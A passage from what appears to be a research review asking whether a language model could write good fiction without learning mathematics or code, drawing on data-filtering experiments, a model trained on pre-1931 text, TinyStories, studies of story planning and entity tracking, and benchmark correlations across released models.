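A filtered model is already close to an oracle model, so it should relearn slowly by the standard that distinguishes removing a skill from suppressing it. But that standard is relative. The 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that retraining takes 7,000 times as long, and larger models needed a smaller share of their original pretraining compute to catch up. A capable model can already read well and follow an argument, so it may learn a new subject quickly even if it was never trained on it.

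Filtering out mathematics would have to start early, since applying a filter only after the first 40% of training made it about ten times less effective. Labelling errors also matter. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably. A developer can compensate by having the filter remove anything suspicious, and larger models can learn the wanted skills from what is left, but performance falls somewhat on all skills.

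Such a filter would probably work well on code, which looks unlike prose. Mathematics would be harder to filter than medicine, because medical knowledge has its own vocabulary, while a story can teach subtraction with words like "left", "older" and "change from a shilling". Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds tokens related to a subject, which are not always the ones that teach the skill. They also recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from short quotations in those pages. A model can probably learn a little arithmetic from scattered sums in the same way.

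### A model that has read almost nothing written after 1930

Another way to withhold programming is to train on text from before it existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The researchers also trained a twin with the same design and amount of compute on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages.

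To test whether such models could program, the researchers gave several pairs of old-text and web-trained models the HumanEval problems, with other Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts per problem. The old-text models did far worse than the web-trained ones, but they solved some problems and improved slowly and steadily with scale.

Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one problem, the model had to write the decoder for a function in the prompt that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model could also find a one-character change by luck in 100 attempts.

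A model trained only on old text therefore has almost no programming ability, even at a size where current models usually code well. It can still write a little code when the prompt includes examples, despite never having seen any in training, and the slow improvement with scale suggests that a larger model would do better with the same examples. The HumanEval test does not measure how much fine-tuning talkie would need to become a competent programmer.

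Talkie did, however, score about as well as its twin on numeracy and basic language understanding. It did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved that gap. The researchers suspect the rest comes from poorly scanned text and a different mix of subjects.

This is the clearest sign that a developer cannot remove arithmetic from a model by choosing old prose. Talkie's corpus, however, included scientific journals, which contain far more mathematics than novels do. Its twin learned from general web pages, without the large mathematical collections that developers normally add, so matching it is a modest achievement. Levine and colleagues report average accuracy on simple numeracy tasks, which is weak evidence about performance on competition problems like those in MATH. A model trained only on pre-1931 fiction would probably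 be worse at arithmetic than talkie but still able to do some.

### What leaked into talkie

The cutoff date did not keep out all later text, even though Levine and colleagues used a classifier to find and remove text that was out of place for 1930. The model knew that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and could name some of his legislation, and it knew a few details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through a wrong date in a library record or a modern introduction to an old book. There is little sign that Python got in the same way, given how simple the model's correct programs were.

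The training that taught talkie to hold conversations was another possible source of leakage. To avoid modern chat data, the researchers first made examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and collections of poems and fables. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's responses, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They accept that this shaped its behaviour in modern ways. After this kind of training, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in lists, like a web article.

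Anyone who builds a fiction model from filtered text will have to decide whether to use a modern model when teaching it to follow a brief. A modern model is a convenient judge or conversation partner, but as a judge it may favor tidy step-by-step explanations, and its conversations may contain arithmetic. A developer could filter those conversations as strictly as the pretraining text.

Models also learn less efficiently from scanned old books. In controlled tests using the same compute, models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning systems make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which historical training text is meant to exclude.

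Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They do not appear to have released it by early December. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a much better test for fiction, since readers could compare its stories directly with those of a web-trained twin. Talkie's published tests include no judgement of its stories.

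### Stories written as training data

The strictest way to control what a model learns is to generate all of its training text. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large number of short children's stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. To vary the stories, they required each one to include a few randomly chosen words.

Eldan and Li then trained small models on these stories from random weights. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of talkie, could write fluent, mostly consistent stories several paragraphs long. GPT-2 models more than ten times larger, trained on ordinary web text, often failed to keep a story consistent. Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade the stories for grammar, creativity and consistency, as a teacher would. Models could write grammatically at smaller sizes than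 they needed to write consistently.

This is the closest existing test of distilling a capable teacher into a new student using only fiction, although the students learned from the finished text without seeing the teacher's probabilities. It shows that a model can learn to tell a simple, coherent story without any training on code or mathematical exercises. Simple storytelling can evidently be learned on its own, unlike the composite parity task, where networks trained only on that task learned nothing.

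But the stories are very simple. A child loses a toy, a friend helps, and everyone goes home happy. Such a plot needs little memory and almost no planning, so the result doesn't show whether a novel with a dozen characters would also be possible. The training stories came from models that could already write plots, and a model from the same family graded the results. Eldan and Li were studying how small a coherent language model could be, so they had no reason to test programming or multi-step arithmetic, and their models could presumably do neither.

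Much of the later work applied the method to subjects other than fiction. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) used carefully selected and generated text to train a small model that was good at Python rather than fiction. This work kept the general idea that a narrow, clean corpus lets a small model do one thing surprisingly well. Nobody appears to have scaled the method up to adult fiction while deliberately excluding mathematics and code.

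### When the wider skill stays

All these experiments used small models or unusual text. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to withhold one skill, hacking, from a large commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding.

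The cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had a small effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version was still very capable at hacking.

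General coding skill probably explains much of what remained. In the test that Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The flaws were in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and had been disclosed only recently, so the model could hardly have memorised many of the answers. To find a flaw, it has to read unfamiliar code, work out what happens with unexpected input, and debug its own attempts, all of which ordinary programming teaches.

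The scores support that explanation. Further training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3 with the security data and by 47.7 without it. Assuming that Moonshot's filter removed most of the relevant material, about five-sixths of the improvement came without that data.

The timing of the filter is another possible explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Maier adds that the company applied the filter in the middle stage of training and in reinforcement learning. Anything about hacking that Kimi K3 had already read in pretraining would still have been in the weights, and better general training might have taught the model to use it. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through pretraining, and Moonshot's filtering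 began only after pretraining had ended.

Moonshot's comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them would require pretraining a version of Kimi K3 without security material and then giving it the same coding practice. That model would probably score below 81%, but a score near zero would be surprising, because hacking is largely programming applied to a particular goal.

Code is therefore easier than arithmetic to withhold from a fiction model. A developer can leave out all programming, including the general ability from which hacking can re-emerge, because a novelist doesn't need it. Elementary arithmetic is more like hacking in Moonshot's model. It develops from counting, comparing and keeping track of quantities, which a fiction model needs in order to remember, for example, how many guests in a country house are still alive.

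## Studies of fiction: whether good stories need the reasoning used in mathematics and code

Whether a model could lose mathematics and code and still write good stories depends on which parts of storytelling use the same abilities. Keeping track of how many characters are still alive takes some counting, for example, while describing the rain does not. The evidence is indirect, but planning seems to improve stories, while extra training aimed at mathematics and code has not clearly improved fiction.

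### The parts of creative writing

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence requires formal reasoning (including mathematics and logic), world knowledge, situation tracking and social reasoning. A model with only formal competence could write a grammatical sentence in which a butler who died earlier in the story pours the tea.

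Creative writing uses these abilities in different proportions:

| Part of writing | Main abilities | Likely dependence on mathematics or code |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level style | Formal competence | Low |
| Character psychology | Social reasoning, world knowledge | Low |
| Plot planning | Situation tracking, social reasoning, some formal reasoning | Moderate |
| Consistency of facts, time and objects | Situation tracking, sometimes arithmetic | Highest |

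The last column is a guess, and the boundaries are rough. Irony, for example, is a matter of style but also depends on what a reader will infer.

In people, language is fairly separate from mathematics and coding. Mahowald and colleagues review brain scans in which the areas that process language respond to sentences but not to arithmetic, logic or computer programs. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still solve arithmetic problems. Mathematics, logic and reading code rely on other areas, known as the multiple demand network. Following a long narrative probably relies on a third network, the default network, and working out what a character believes relies on a fourth. So even these harder parts of understanding a story seem largely separate from mathematics. But following a plot is easier than inventing one, and a language model need not be organised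 like a brain.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looked for a similar division in five language models by finding the circuits for five formal and five functional tasks. The formal circuits shared few parts with the functional ones or with each other, so the models had no single language region. When the researchers tested circuits on other tasks, the formal circuits did better on formal tasks than on functional ones, which suggests a partial separation. But circuit studies need short tasks with clear answers, so this is weak evidence about writing a whole story.

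### A mystery that depends on a timetable

The end of a detective story shows how unevenly the demands can fall:

| Sentence | What it takes to write |
|---|---|
| The fire had sunk to a red seam, and nobody wanted to be the one to stir it. | Style |
| "I came on the 9.10," said Pell, a little too readily. | Psychology |
| Every train from the city took fifty minutes, and Lady Ash had died in her locked study at 9.45. | Planning: the times must support the alibi |
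| She had lent the only key to her nephew, who had passed it to Pell. | Tracking an object |
| Inspector Crane held up Pell's ticket, which the guard had punched on the 8.40. | Planning: the clue must break the alibi |
| "So you arrived at half past nine, with a quarter of an hour to walk up to the house." | Arithmetic |
| "And you still had the key." | Tracking an object |
| Pell looked at his wife, and she looked at the fire. | Psychology and style |

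Only one sentence requires a calculation when the model writes it, but the plot works only because of two sums:

9.10 + 50 minutes = 10.00, after the death
8.40 + 50 minutes = 9.30, before the death

A model without arithmetic could write every other sentence as well as before but wrongly have Pell arrive at ten to ten, which would ruin the solution. It could avoid the error by being vague ("the earlier train would have brought you here in time"), but vagueness about times would take away much of a timetable mystery's appeal, though far less of a love story's.

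None of this requires algebra or Python, but the inspector's deduction is a two-step word problem, much like the easiest ones in GSM8K. A model that could reliably invent such mysteries would probably solve some of the problems in that test. For this kind of plot, then, the requirement to write as well as before conflicts with the requirement to fail at grade-school mathematics.

*Lost in Stories* (2026) sorts consistency errors in stories into 19 types, most of which have little to do with numbers. Four clearly involve clock times, durations, simultaneous events or quantities. Others include characters forgetting their own abilities, changes in someone's appearance and confusion about whose viewpoint the reader is following. The number of types doesn't indicate how often each error occurs, but researchers could use the same scheme to test which errors increase after a model loses mathematics.

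*ConWriter* (2026) uses that scheme to measure error density:

error density = errors / (words / 10,000)

A 6,000-word story with three errors scores 5, the equivalent of five errors per 10,000 words. The score adjusts for length because longer stories have more chances to contradict themselves, although a model can also lower its score by writing much less than the prompt asked for. *ConWriter* adds a separate component to control consistency while a model writes. Similarly, a developer could have an ordinary program check the times in a timetable, so the fiction model would not need to do the sums.

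### Keeping track of who has what

The best evidence that training on code improves a skill fiction needs comes from studies of entity tracking, the ability to follow how people and things change during a text. Code might help a model learn this skill because a programmer has to know what value each variable holds as a program runs.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared language models with versions of the same models trained further on code. Each test described the contents of seven boxes, then up to 12 changes, such as moving a map from one box to another. The model had to state what each box contained at the end. Code training consistently improved results for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and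 for Gemma, where neither version beat informed guessing on the harder cases.

Extra training on mathematics had no consistent benefit. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama with further mathematical training, correctly answered 47.9% of the cases with at least one change, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. Mistral usually got worse after such training. Some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, so the comparison between mathematics and code is not quite fair. The experiments also had no control models with as much extra training on ordinary text, so part of the apparent benefit of code could come from more training of any kind.

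Later work casts doubt on whether stories require code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short narratives instead of boxes. Typically, a woman puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, and then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The researchers checked whether a model gave higher probability to a continuation in which she takes the key from the right place. People given a similar choice, with 40 seconds to read and 15 to answer, were right 79.3% of the time.

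A Pythia model with 410 million parameters did about as well as the people, and the 12-billion-parameter version reached 89.6%. Replacing the objects with invented words barely changed the results, so the models were not just guessing that keys belong in boxes. Pythia's training text was mostly natural language but included some code. The experiment therefore shows that tracking objects in a simple story does not require a model specialised in code, but it leaves open whether a model trained without any code could do it. Drożdż and Heilbron note that much larger models still do worse than people at finding plot holes in longer stories.

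Two of the researchers behind the original comparison later helped to study how models solve the boxes task. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the locations of objects from a model's internal activity. Just before CodeLlama-13B named a box's contents, the classifiers could tell whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. But they could identify which box held a given object less than 30% of the time. The model apparently gathers the relevant information when asked about a box, rather than keeping a running record of every box. This makes it less likely that code helps by teaching models to update a record step by step, as a program would.

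The method is also fragile because when something leaves a box, the model marks its name as unlikely everywhere, not just in that box. If a character in a story burned one letter and kept another, the model might treat both as gone.

Tang and colleagues repeat the earlier conclusion that code training helps but did not retest it. There is therefore good evidence that code training helps with a puzzle that resembles a program, but much weaker evidence that it helps with fiction. In the pretraining experiments by Petty and colleagues, code even lowered scores on reasoning about fantasy situations.

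### Learning to reason from stories alone

People often confuse two claims about reasoning and fiction. One is that a model writes better stories if it works out a plan before it starts. The other is that it writes better stories if it was trained on mathematics or coding. The first could easily be true without the second, since novelists outline their books without using mathematics. If so, a developer could teach a fiction model to reason about stories without teaching it mathematics or coding.

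Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, tested the first claim. They collected 30 recent novels and trained a model to plan the next chapter. The model received an outline of the whole story, a summary of earlier chapters, descriptions of three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of what should happen next. It reasoned about this material and wrote a detailed plan. A second, fixed copy of the model then measured how much the plan helped it predict the chapter that the author had actually written:

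improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a reward based on the percentage by which a plan lowered perplexity. The reward was 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 for 1% to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. For example, a plan that lowered perplexity from 20 to 19.7, a 1.5% improvement, would receive a reward of 0.9. The reward did not involve mathematics or code.

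The researchers compared the trained planner with three alternatives, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judges were people who worked in creative writing.

| Alternative | How it writes the next chapter | Judges preferring the trained planner |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Directly from the story information | 76.5% |
| Untrained reasoning | After making a plan, with no extra training | 64.7% |
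| Supervised fine-tuning | Directly, after training on the real chapters | 90.0% |

Each comparison had only 20 judgements. The first two percentages match 13 and 11 wins out of 17, with three ties left out. If each win were a coin flip, there would be at least 13 wins in 17 about 2% of the time and at least 11 about 17% of the time. There is therefore reasonable evidence that planning and training together beat the base model, but weak evidence that the training improved on untrained planning. The supervised model did poorly because it tended to repeat itself after training on few books.

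Judges preferred the planner to the base model for creativity (81.2%) and language (80.0%), but showed little preference on plot (52.9%) or characters (46.7%). If reasoning mainly helped a model keep events in order, we would expect plot to have improved most.

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) trained models more directly on story logic. The model received a very short story with one event changed and had to write a new ending. Another language model rewarded it for a recognisable narrative structure, in which something disrupts a stable situation and characters respond until a new stable situation forms. In one test story, Kimmy's plane crashed on the way to Paris, killing everyone on board. A model fine-tuned on human endings still had her visit the museums, while one trained with the new reward described the wreckage. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters,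 this training produced more logical and complete endings than supervised fine-tuning, as judged mostly by a language model. Avoiding mistakes like the museum visit clearly takes some reasoning, but not arithmetic.

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) tested ten models on filling gaps in stories. Explicit instructions to reason improved the results only modestly, and instructions to consider counterfactuals made them worse.

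These experiments support training a model to plan using only stories. But Qwen and Llama had already learned plenty of mathematics, so the experiments do not show that this would work in a model without it. A model might need some of that earlier practice before it could make a useful plan.

### Stories from models trained for mathematics and code

Reasoning models offer a more direct test of the second claim, since much of their extra training is in mathematics and code. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its pretrained base. It also compared GPT-5, at two settings for reasoning length, with the older GPT-4o. The models wrote 60 pairs of stories from 20 premises. Seven English and psychology students chose the better story in each pair without knowing which model wrote which,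 and language models also graded the stories.

| Comparison | Readers preferring the reasoning model | 95% interval | Pairs in which the model judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 42.9% | 27.4–57.5% | 95% |
| GPT-5 (automatic) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4–77.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7–80.8% | 100% |

Readers showed no clear preference in any of the three comparisons. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in too many ways for their comparison to reveal much about reasoning. The DeepSeek pair is better matched, though R1's extra training also changed its style and data. Readers tended to find R1's stories more emotional (61.4%) but less engaging (39.3%). In the high-effort setting, GPT-5 used about 1.5 times as many reasoning tokens, but its share of votes rose by only 2.9 points, well within chance.

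If practice in mathematics and code made models much better at short fiction, R1 should have done better than it did. The result is weak evidence about novels, where keeping a long plot consistent matters more. V3 was also already good at mathematics, so comparing it with R1 only tests the effect of extra skill. Even if extra skill doesn't improve a model's fiction, losing mathematics altogether could still make it worse.

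In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues separated the stages of training more finely. They tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model after pretraining and after each of three later stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version continued stories from *The New Yorker* and two collections by less established writers. The table gives the *New Yorker* results.

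| Writer | Unevenness of topic changes | Variation in style between stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Pretrained model | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 |

The first measure is the standard deviation of the distances in meaning between consecutive sentences, divided by their average. A story that stays on one subject and then changes abruptly scores higher than one that moves on at a steady pace. Stories by human writers scored higher. The final model's consecutive sentences were slightly further apart on average, but the distances were more even.

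Emotional content also changed between the pretrained model and the final model. The share of sentences containing conflict fell from 47% to 7.5%, compared with about 20% in human continuations. The share of neutral sentences rose from about 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in human continuations.

Both measures in the table barely changed during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Almost all the flattening happened in earlier stages, so this stage is probably not what makes the model's fiction bland. Skipping it would do little to restore variety, at least in this model. But the earlier stages may also have included mathematics, and Li and colleagues did not separate the effects of different training data. They do not say whether readers would enjoy the flatter stories less.

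### Why writing examples needed general data

*COIG-Writer* (2025) could be read as evidence that fiction needs reasoning data. It introduced 1,665 examples of Chinese creative writing, each with a likely prompt and an account of the decisions behind the text. The examples cover 51 genres, including novels, poetry and advertising. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, alone or with general data, and compared each version with one trained only on 20,000 general examples. Four people judged the results.

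| General examples added to the writing examples | Wins on Chinese prompts | Wins on English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| 2,000 | 42.2% | 30.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 42.2% |
| 20,000 | 62.7% | 46.5% |

The writing examples helped in Chinese only with the largest amount of general data, and never helped in English. Without general data, the model answered 12% of the English prompts in Chinese.

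The general data came from DeepSeek-R1's answers and a large reasoning dataset, and collections like these usually contain a lot of mathematics and code. But the best mixture was 13 times as large as the writing examples alone, and the researchers did not try adding 20,000 examples of ordinary prose, so the improvement could come from reasoning practice, more varied language or more training.

The researchers' own explanation supports the possibility of a fiction model without mathematics. They think the writing examples taught narrative logic, while the general data kept the language natural. The model trained only on general data, which included reasoning problems, wrote fluently but failed to connect its paragraphs, so practice on those problems had not taught it to construct a story. If the general data mainly kept the writing fluent, letters, essays and novels might work just as well.

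### How far to trust the judges

Language models are poor judges of small differences in fiction. In the study of psychological depth, the model judge chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs overall, but readers did so in only 55.2% of votes. On the DeepSeek pairs, the judge agreed with the readers' overall preferences only 30% of the time. Its scores had correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.64) when the researchers tested it on older stories, but those stories varied much more in quality. The judge also tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. Zierstek and colleagues did not ask a language model to give overall ratings of their book-writing model because they think such judges cannot reliably tell good writing from bad. The slightly higher win rates for code-trained models in the study by Aryabumi and colleagues also came from a language-model judge.

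Human readers pose a different problem because they often disagree with one another. In the psychological-depth study, any two readers chose the same story only 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Carelessness doesn't fully explain this, since all seven readers agreed on a few pairs where one story was clearly better.

Readers can disagree about whether a story is logical. In one story that Liu and colleagues used, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money and looks for something else he can afford. One annotator called this impossible, but another assumed that Evan had left behind only the large sum for the bicycle and still had his everyday cash.

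This makes it hard to show that a model still writes as well after losing mathematics. With 20 pairs and seven readers, the psychological-depth study could reliably detect a preference only if readers chose one side at least about 63% of the time. If they preferred the original model's stories 55% of the time, a study of that size would probably miss it, and detecting it would take roughly seven times as many pairs. Errors in dates, quantities and timetables should be easier to measure because readers can check them, for example by working out whether Pell's train could have arrived before the murder.

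## Patterns across released models

Companies have released hundreds of models, and comparing them costs far less than training new ones. If writing depends on the abilities used in mathematics and coding, the models that do best at those subjects should also write the best fiction. They often do, but this may be because a developer who can afford to make a model good at one skill can usually afford to make it good at the others.

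### What factor analysis measures

Factor analysis accounts for differences in many test scores with a few underlying quantities. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the rest, a single number for each model can reproduce most of the table. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

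For K tests that all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (K − 1) r) / K

If writing, mathematics and coding scores all correlated with one another at 0.8, the first principal component would explain (1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3, or 87%, of the variance. The three scores would largely rise and fall together across models, but we could not tell why from this figure alone.

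### One large factor and some smaller ones

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models, mostly from the time of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. Three factors explained 82% of the variation, and the researchers labelled them comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). GSM8K and MATH belonged almost entirely to the reasoning factor, while questions about the plots of books and films belonged to comprehension. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, the ability to predict ordinary text. The tasks did not include coding, and Burnell and colleagues note that writing poetry or novels may involve abilities they did not test.

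*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found a much larger general factor than Burnell and colleagues did. Across 77 pretrained models and eight tests, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, the third mainly reflected programming, and the three together explained about 97%. The results differ partly because Burnell and colleagues' method divides shared variation among several correlated factors.

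Ruan and colleagues' second component suggests that mathematics and coding vary together to some extent, separately from general ability. But the sample included models with extra training on code, so the pattern may partly reflect what developers chose to train their models on.

Newer analyses also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that it explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports 90% across 19 models and five tests. Krakauer then subtracted this factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The arithmetic almost guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence of a trade-off between skills. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the factor, so the remainders of a model's five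 scores must add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25.

### Larger models improve at everything

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that training compute and release date strongly affect these figures. A model from 2019 will do worse than a model from 2025 on almost any test, so scores can correlate even between unrelated tests.

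An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that writing and mathematics correlate at 0.80 across many models, and that each correlates with training compute at 0.85. The partial correlation estimates how closely writing and mathematics are related among models with the same compute:

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.0775 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.28

Across all the models, mathematics scores would account for 64% of the variation in writing (0.80²). With compute held fixed, they would account for only about 8% (0.28²). The partial correlation is also very sensitive to the inputs, and would fall to about −0.05 if each skill correlated with compute at 0.90 instead.

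The same formula can be applied to the published figures. Burnell and colleagues report a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension has a correlation of 0.70 with model size (on a logarithmic scale), and reasoning has a correlation of 0.51 with it. With size held fixed, the correlation between comprehension and reasoning falls to about 0.25, and the correlation between language modelling and reasoning falls from 0.22 to about −0.04. These estimates are rough because they come from only 29 models.

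*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analyzes the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. Adjusting for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor, which explained 72% of the variation captured by the factors, is largely a proxy for size. This may overstate the role of size, because transforming the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits of each test split the general factor into several smaller ones, even when the analysis did not include size.

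The remaining correlation of 0.48 could still come from other shared causes. Parameter count is only part of compute, and two models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of text. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mathematical skill was strongly associated with the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning was more closely linked to model size. Release date also matters, since the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77% when Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time.

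A low partial correlation would not prove that the skills are separable either, because nearly every recent model can do at least simple arithmetic.

### Uneven strengths

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, much as in the single-algorithm hypothesis. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. Test scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

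Epoch AI looked for differences between models that the general factor didn't explain. That factor, the first component, accounted for about half the variation. The second component was only borderline significant, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks such as operating a computer, and low if they were good at understanding video or at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

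A later method compares a model's strengths directly. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the organisation's general index predicts a model's score on a test from the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D and a slope α:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α (C − D)))

To measure mathematics alone, Epoch AI keeps each test's difficulty (D) and slope (α) fixed and finds the capability (C) that best fits the model's mathematics scores. Suppose a mathematics test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a general capability of 155 should score 62%. If it scores 73% on this test and similar ones, its mathematics index is 160, so it is better at mathematics than its general capability suggests.

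By this measure, Claude models have usually been better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores would predict. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the mathematics indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores, while the advantage in software remained. Mathematics and coding can therefore improve at different rates.

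### Rankings for creative writing

None of these analyses shows where fiction fits. The best evidence comes from Arena (2026), a website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Its creative-writing ranking for 22 November 2026 covers 425 models and about 1.5 million votes. Claude Fable 5.2 is first with a rating of 1,525, four points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of d points gives this chance of winning a vote:

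1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a four-point lead wins about 50.6% of the time. Even the first-place model, which is 43 points ahead of the fifteenth, beats it only 56% of the time, so small differences in rank near the top mean little.

Several of the models that rank highest for creative writing also rank near the top for coding. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked fourth for creative writing and, on the same day, first on Arena's ranking for software prompts, though that ranking is based on votes, which cannot establish whether a program works. Ruby on Rails (2026), from the project behind the widely used web framework, tested 17 models on 21 coding tasks, with three runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1, which ranks ninth in creative writing, tied for first place by succeeding in 92% of its runs.

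Other models are much better at creative writing than at coding or mathematics, or the reverse. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranks 13th in creative writing but came 14th of the 17 models in the coding test, with 71%. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90% and 84% in that test but are not among the top 15 for writing. The contrast is clearer between two OpenAI models released in early 2025. The small reasoning model o3-mini was much better than GPT-4.5 at competition mathematics, but it ranks 231st for creative writing at its high setting, while GPT-4.5 ranks 71st. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model designed to be good at reasoning and mathematics, ranks 330th for creative writing.

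Narrow training on code seems to make fiction worse. Code Llama 34B, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, ranks 404th, behind the much smaller general model Llama 2 13B Chat at 399th. Differences in their conversational training may explain some of the gap. The general index shows a similar gap. In Epoch AI's data, the code specialist DeepSeek Coder 33B scores 95.6, compared with 117.0 for Yi-34B, a general model of about the same size released on the same day.

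Training in reasoning has no such consistent effect. Some developers have released two versions of a model, one of which had extra training in reasoning. Their places in Arena's creative-writing ranking are:

| General version | Rank | Reasoning version | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 190 | DeepSeek-R1 | 160 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 154 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 166 |
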